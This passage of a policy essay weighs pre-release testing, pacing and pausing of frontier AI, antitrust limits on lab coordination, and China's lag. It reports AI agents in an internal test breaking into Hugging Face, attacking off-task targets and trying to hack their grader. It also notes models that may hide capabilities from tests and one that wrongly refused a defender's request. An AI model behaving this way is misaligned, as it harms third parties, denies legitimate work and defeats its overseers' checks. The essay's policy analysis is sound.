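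Blocking releases is only one of several options that Anthropic offers lawmakers. An agency could fine a developer, ban its further releases until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under one suggested safeguard, the agency would need a specific violation to act, rather than just its own opinion of the risk. Examples include a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the company or evaluator that the company's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Another safeguard would require the agency to go to court. These limits are meant to stop officials from punishing companies they dislike. That worry looked more reasonable within days, when the Commerce Department abruptly restricted one of Anthropic's models.

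OpenAI's plan relies on publicity. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would have to disclose the findings and explain how it responded. This could work fairly well on companies that sell to banks and hospitals, since few of them would want to launch a product just after a government laboratory had called it dangerous. It would work worst on a company that was short of money or about to lose its lead, which is also the company most likely to take the risk.

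The deadline weakens the plan further. In a line-by-line critique also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the test matters only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff and equipment to finish it. If Congress gave CAISI the duty but not the money, companies could wait for the deadline to pass. Without any deadline, though, an understaffed agency could hold up a model indefinitely. A sensible compromise, which neither company proposed, might be to extend the deadline automatically when early results are worrying.

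### From proposals to bills

In September, Lehane went further than OpenAI had in June, calling for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development itself should slow or stop. He still pointed to the June plan as the route to a federal law, and he didn't ask Congress to create a power to block releases.

Anthropic seemed to move the other way. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. As Bot Mutiny reports in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

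The word "imminent" is a problem for any test before release, because a test can show that a model would help someone build a weapon but can rarely show that someone is about to build one.

The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court to block the model. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

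A spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework. This is partly true, since the framework had listed going to court as an option. But in June Anthropic had also suggested licensing evaluators, rating them and assigning them to companies at random, so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. The draft instead let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes. Its head of federal affairs admitted that the section overriding state laws was not precise enough.

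Congress now has stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and all three would let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
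- The SAFE AI Act, which so far exists only as a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before internal as well as external use, and the models would have to meet standards set by the government.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. She says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other rules would take 18 months to start. At the present pace, companies could release several generations of models in that time.

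### The same test for foreign models

A rule that covers only American developers would give foreign ones an advantage in the American market. This became a practical concern in July, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and officials began to consider restricting Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if they found a flaw.

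Beijing could hardly object in principle to testing before release, because China's internet regulator already screens every AI model offered to the public there, including foreign ones. That screening checks for forbidden content more than for dangerous abilities. American testers would not always need a Chinese company's cooperation, because they can download an open-weight model themselves. A US government institute has already done a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3.

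But a market rule mainly affects people who obey the law. It could stop American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed testing, and banks from building on it. This would matter for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more hardware than most people own. A criminal could still rent machines abroad to run it. Equal testing therefore does more to make the rules fair to American companies than to keep dangerous models away from attackers.

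The same test could also treat open and closed models very differently. OpenAI wants government buyers to rely on tests of the whole system, including its safeguards. With an open-weight model, the user decides whether to keep the safeguards. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older essay from the Centre for Future Generations, says that removing them can cost as little as $200. A realistic test would therefore have to include the open model without safeguards, and the open model would fail more often than a closed model with the same abilities. That may be the right result, but it would worry the 179 AI companies that signed a letter asking officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

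Anthropic's thresholds would need to change too. A foreign lab that trained a powerful model cheaply and gave it away might earn less than $500 million and spend less than $1 billion, and so be exempt from the rules. For foreign models, a threshold based on capabilities would make more sense from the start than one based on training costs. Anthropic concedes that such a threshold may eventually make more sense.

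### Whether a free rival makes withholding pointless

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, from July, supported an evaluation period followed by release in stages, starting with trusted institutions. It did so even though it judged that Chinese labs were only months behind, that restrictions would buy "months, or a year at most", and that a permanent block was unworkable. If a Chinese company gives away a similar model, holding back an American one may only inconvenience honest customers.

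These views are compatible. In the calculation above, H should include only harm that would not have happened anyway. If an equally capable model is already free to download, H is small and a long test is hard to justify. If the new model is six months ahead of anything an attacker can download, there is time for a month of tests and a few months of trusted access. Repairs that defenders make during those months will also protect them when a free model of equal capability arrives.

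Release can also help rivals catch up sooner by making distillation possible. The Economist expected Chinese labs to need longer to match Mythos partly because American companies were cracking down on distillation. The substitution objection is therefore strong against long bans and delays to models behind the frontier, but much weaker against a short delay for the leading model. It would become stronger if the gap between that model and its rivals shrank to weeks.

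### Whether the rules would protect the biggest companies

Suspicion is reasonable when the largest AI companies ask for regulation. Khan describes compulsory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Lehane answers that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories. That would spare a small company only until it became a serious competitor, which is when the established companies would most like to slow it down.

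Public funding could remove much of the direct cost. Large companies' influence over the tests is a harder problem, because they have the models, the methods and many of the people who know how to use them. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable company it deals with. The Economist would let industry bodies do much of the oversight under government supervision, as they do in finance and electric power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed something similar. Using industry bodies would bring in expertise quickly, but it would also let companies help write the tests for their future competitors. Khan thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier labs to examine.

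### Regulating uses or companies instead

Some critics would rather punish harmful uses than regulate models. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, and a law against them doesn't delay anyone else's work. This approach works for harms that victims can recover from and police can trace. It does little to stop an attacker in a country that won't extradite him or a pathogen that is already spreading.

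Rules for the whole company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, can't replace tests of the models, because even a well-run company can train a model with abilities it didn't expect. Such rules are still useful, since computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a company's security and internal use of AI can matter as much as any one product. The June proposals already include much of this approach. Anthropic would cover only large developers and make them report on risks across all their main models, while OpenAI wants yearly audits of a company's safety controls.

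### What delay costs

The abilities that make a model dangerous also make it useful, so delaying its release also harms people, though that harm is harder to see. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite nuclear power as a warning. They argue that excessive regulation kept it from being cheap, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. They also think governments are bad at predicting technology, that early rules are hard to remove, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries anyway. In April they advised spending heavily on the government's ability to understand and test AI, and regulating only when the need became clear.

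Amodei thinks the need is now clear, so the dispute is partly about timing. OpenAI's plan follows some of Winter and Bullock's advice, since it would build up CAISI before making CAISI's evaluations compulsory.

Review before release could take too long. In his essay, Amodei names drugs as one model for regulating AI, but he also complains that drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, partly because regulators assume that most new drugs will fail. He says he worries more about slow regulation of AI's products than of AI itself. But developers replace frontier models so quickly that even a six-month review could make many of them obsolete before release.

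Restrictions can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model misclassified the request as hacking and refused, according to Just Security, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. The Economist argues that holding back several generations of models would give great power to the few people with access, then cause chaos when everyone else received them at once.

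These are good reasons to keep tests short and give defenders early access, but much weaker reasons to skip a few weeks of testing, since the nuclear example involves decades of lost electricity.

### What the argument takes for granted

The case for waiting assumes that tests can find the dangers that matter. If d in the calculation is close to zero, a month's delay has almost no benefit. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, although both companies list them among the main dangers. CFG adds that users may discover new abilities by giving a model extra tools or training, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. The case for waiting is stronger for hacking, where tests are better developed.

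The case for testing before release also depends on most of the danger coming with release, but theft and accidents like the Hugging Face break-in can happen without one. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders about such incidents, asking for mandatory independent audits and more scrutiny of models before internal as well as external deployment (ARI, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would do much the same. But companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so making staff wait for a test before using them would slow development too.

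## The case for slowing development itself

Limits on release don't cover a model that only its developer uses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and no customer was involved. A company that keeps its best model to itself can also use it to help build the next one. People who want development itself to slow think these risks are growing faster than anyone's ability to manage them.

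METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year (cited in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Safety research and legislation move much more slowly.

Progress is fast partly because AI now does much of the work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The far end of this trend is full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic stresses that AI has not reached that point, but flaws could pass from one model to the next well before then. Felstead quotes the company's fear that today's rare misbehaviour "could compound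 as the models build their successors". For example, a model that sometimes cheats on tests might help write the tests for its replacement.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Hugging Face incident itself did very little damage, so how worrying it is depends on how fast capabilities grow.

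### Pacing, a pause and a ban

Pacing allows training to continue but limits how fast capabilities rise. Amodei describes it as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. "Aligning" a model means getting it to act as its developers intend.

A pause stops work on more capable models until some condition is met. The best-known attempt was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all labs to halt large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause,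 what ends it and who decides.

Felstead summarises Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's proposed answers to some of these questions. Testers would check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the other developers would stop building similar ones. Work would resume once someone had investigated the danger and the model met safety thresholds set in advance.

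A ban forbids a type of system altogether, perhaps until certain conditions are met. In October 2025 a group of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders asked for a ban on superintelligence until it was reliably safe and controllable, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Any such ban faces this difficulty, because it has to apply before superintelligence exists, and the earlier it applies, the more useful AI it forbids. Congress has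 not passed the bill, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

Pacing requires companies to give up the least, but it may be the hardest to write into a rule. An inspector checking a pause has to find out whether a large training run is under way. To check pacing, the inspector would also need an agreed measure of how much more capable one model is than another.

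### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that capabilities might soon advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

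According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the letter asked for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would become necessary but that it would be negligent to have no plan. Jason Wolfe, another signatory from OpenAI, wanted to start with more openness about training and internal use, since the public can't make decisions about things it doesn't know are happening.

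On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. According to a count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind and its parent. They were about 4% of the three workforces combined, so the letter is weak evidence of what a typical employee thinks.

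The letter is better evidence about the people in charge. Amodei signed it, along with Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI added that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down.

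The signatories didn't agree on much beyond the request. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as "viemccoy" opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, found the letter far too soft. He objected that it described a better future only as "not guaranteed" when experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against machines that were improving themselves.

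Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees with much of this but defends the letter's vague wording because it let people with very different fears sign. The drawback is that the letter shows broad support for being able to slow down but almost none for doing so at any particular time.

### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and said that companies must slow down now. He proposed three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

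1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like that of an employee, to check that it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to whether anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others. The second and third need cooperation, and in November Amodei turned to legislation that would make some of it compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

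1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. They also disclose serious incidents, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, and also internal use or training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
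3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The law moderates the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The power to block training is the largest change from Anthropic's earlier proposals. Its June framework and the draft bill that leaked in October mainly covered what a company could release. Under the November principles, a regulator could block the training of a model even if the company never planned to release it. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He would also leave states free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability merely because they followed the federal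 rules.

Anthropic has itself delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, puts the delay at six weeks or more and quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is commercially substantial, but Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and it would take almost nine six-week delays to add up to one year.

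The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a two-week wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% at most, and by less if researchers kept working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and it is probably more useful for testing how such a rule would work than for slowing development.

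In the same essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes careful companies can build AI safely, and that Anthropic can pull its rivals towards better practices by showing that those practices attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in a position to do this, and so encourages others to race as well. He considers this a bad trade-off if the safety standards at the top are still far too low.

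### The argument against racing

Most of these proposals assume that a country gives something up by slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes this, arguing that racing is against a country's own interests even if AGI is possible soon. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Under the paper's definition, a country races if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else.

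They first argue that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, meaning at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI with the wrong goals might take power, and they list four other routes to catastrophe. Whoever controls an obedient AGI might use it to dominate everyone else. A country about to lose the race might start a war to prevent it. Many smaller disruptions might together cause society to collapse. Or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they could no longer take back control.

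Solving alignment would directly address only the first of these. The others require treaties, laws and institutions, and more computing power can't produce those much faster. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

Racing hurts technical safety work too. If it doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. This harm depends on racers not spending enough extra on safety to make up for the lost time, and the authors expect competition to reduce safety spending instead. They add that testing is much less useful if nobody can stop development when the results are bad.

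They then argue that winning the race is worth less than it seems. A small lead may not let one country dominate another, and a large lead is hard to keep because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward and a rival can steal the model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while protection against a determined attack by a powerful state requires level five. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage a data centre or fire missiles at it. AI that rapidly improved itself might produce a longer lead, but humans would also be more likely to lose control of it.

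The paper acknowledges that none of this is conclusive. Better security could protect a lead, for example. But the argument weakens the case for a sprint, because racing brings the extra danger whether or not the racer wins.

Finally, they say that when one country races, its rival has reason to think it must race too, so believing in a race can create one. They didn't think countries were racing to AGI in 2025, when governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems and talent still moved between countries. This argument fits governments better than companies, which already compete hard whatever governments do.

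Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race no matter what, a situation they consider unrealistic. Someone who wants the United States to keep pace with China can answer that a long American pause could be dangerous even if China isn't sprinting to AGI. The paper is therefore a strong argument against making speed the main aim of policy but a weaker one against trying not to fall behind.

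The paper considers two alternatives, deterrence and cooperation. Under deterrence, each side would threaten to sabotage any of the other's projects that went too far. This might buy time, but better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models without huge data centres, and a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war. The paper favours international agreements with compliance checks and penalties for cheating, but concedes that few concrete ideas exist for penalties strong enough to work.

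### Whether a slowdown would help China

A slowdown that applied only to American companies would use up their lead over China. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown that let the least careful developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Amodei proposes holding China back as well, through better security and the measures on chips, data centres and distillation that Anthropic already supported.

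These measures could protect a lead during a short slowdown, but they would work less well in a longer one because Chinese companies would keep improving with the chips they had. Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is much more plausible for a slowdown of six weeks than for the year or two Amodei would like, which is why Amodei's third step, some agreement with China, matters so much. Dean Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since other countries would follow.

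Slowing down would also be expensive at home. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that those shares make up a third of the country's wealth. Investors could lose a great deal if progress came later than expected. But a slowdown wouldn't stop companies from selling the models they already have, which many customers have barely begun to use.

### What the extra time is for

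Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show deception, cheating and hacking, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

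The case for slowing down depends on there being a period worth extending, in which models are capable enough to teach researchers something but not yet capable enough for a mistake to be irreversible. Otherwise, a sceptic could argue that if it was worth waiting for better models in 2023, it might be worth waiting for better ones again. AI also makes the time more productive. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers.

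It is still unclear how much time would be enough. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This gives safety research a goal but no date for reaching it. Amodei believes a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Soares doubts that ordinary security and oversight would ever be enough. A fixed-length slowdown might therefore end too early or last too long, which is an argument for schemes like Alaga and Schuett's, where work resumes once a model passes evaluation.

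### Whether the leaders would benefit

Critics on both the left and the right suspect the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the AI industry can restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei was very worried but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", which took place that November.

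Whether a slowdown favours the leading companies depends on its design. A limit on the most capable models would hold the leaders back while smaller companies caught up. An agreement among the leaders alone could let them spend less on research without fear of losing customers. Costly rules for every developer would mostly keep newcomers out. President Trump asked why companies would seek regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

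Self-interest does not explain the July letter well, since its signatories asked for tools that governments would help build and included people at Meta and several smaller companies. But Anthropic employees made up slightly less than half of the early signatories. The companies' interests are a good reason to let someone else set the limits, and Amodei agrees at least in part. He says nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

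### Why companies say they can't agree among themselves

A company that believes its work is too dangerous could stop. Anthropic says this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. But Anthropic's own delay suggests a company has room to slow down by a few weeks. Mowshowitz thinks individual labs would benefit from moving staff from capabilities to safety, because they invest far too little in safety.

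The obvious way to get a much longer slowdown is for the companies to act together, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output, because rivals would be promising each other not to develop or sell new products.

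Courts might not accept safety as an excuse even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would harm people who never bought the product. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

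The legal risk also depends on how the pause is designed. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties is the most likely to work, but it carries the most legal risk because the terms that make it enforceable also prove that it exists.

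In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On September 18, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement, which they say makes their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint has no leaked emails or secret witnesses and relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance.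 The request for a waiver also counts against the companies, as a sign that they knew the legal risk.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules. Praising the same idea in public is also very different from promising to carry it out, so the suit may fail. But it could make companies' lawyers more cautious about any serious coordination.

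Officials in Washington have shown little sympathy for AI companies' bid for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the bid a ruse.

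Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. But many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, for instance through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it views a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the talk of a waiver suggests.

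That is probably true of sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but it is much less clear for an agreement to hold back new models. A law would largely remove the problem, as Felstead points out, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop aren't conspiring. If Congress adopted Amodei's fourth and fifth principles, his company's rivals would have to slow down whether or not they agreed with him, and nobody would need a waiver.

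## How close China is and whether it would hold back

An American law could make Anthropic and OpenAI slow down together, but it couldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. How long the slowdown could last depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and what they would do during it. Testers have measured the gap many times since April 2026. Whether China would hold back is much harder to judge, partly because the American government hasn't offered to stop too.

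### From test scores to months

To estimate the gap, testers usually score a Chinese model and then find when the best American models had the same score. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, using benchmarks in five domains.

CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method for scoring exams, to combine benchmarks of unequal difficulty. Every model has an ability score *a* and every task a difficulty *b*. In the simplest version, on the scale CAISI uses, the odds that a model solves a task are 10^((*a* − *b*)/400). If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better has odds of ten to one and solves it 91% of the time. CAISI plots a line of American models' scores against their release dates, so a Chinese model's score corresponds to the date at which the line reaches that score. CAISI's parent body, NIST, published a similar assessment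 of GLM-5.2, a model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (NIST, 2026).

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), matches new open models with older closed ones that performed about as well. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them on several simulated networks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the model must complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

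| Chinese model | What the test measured | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Five domains | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Long simulated attack | More than 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall ability | About 6 | NIST |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Long simulated attack | Just under 7 | AISI |
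| GLM-5.3 (August) | Hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Both models that AISI tested did better on short tasks than on long ones. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls in a long attack because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a plan going. It gives the long tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their real ability may be slightly higher.

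Developers rate their own models more generously than outside evaluators do. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the much older GPT-5, except in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. That is possible, but the British institute also found a lag of several months.

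CAISI and AISI seem to disagree about the trend. CAISI found in April that the gap was widening, while AISI found that it had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Both could be right, because a gap in months can shrink while the gap in ability grows. If American models improve by 300 points a year, a Chinese model that is 200 points behind is eight months behind. If American progress doubles to 600 points a year, a model that is 250 points behind is only five months behind.

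### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, caused the biggest dispute. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) says that American leaders had previously taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, ranked K3 above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

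The release dates seem to support him. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, and Fable 5 37 days before it. If K3's ability lies between theirs, it was only five to seven weeks behind. But scaling01 doesn't think these benchmarks show that K3 had caught up.

Harder tests suggest a larger gap. K3's best result was in front-end coding, where people rate the web pages that models produce. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, it scored only about 39%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

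Hacking tests showed a similar weakness. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build attacks from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 software. The best American models ran their own code on the target, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American leaders. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it in six or seven. The institutes ran only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, and their overall score for its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark.

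Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind and probably six. He noted that all its published benchmark scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) than Fable 5 or Sol use in similar tests. K3 was nearly level with the best American models for ordinary commercial work but months behind in the most difficult mathematics and hacking, and hacking matters more to the balance of power than web design does.

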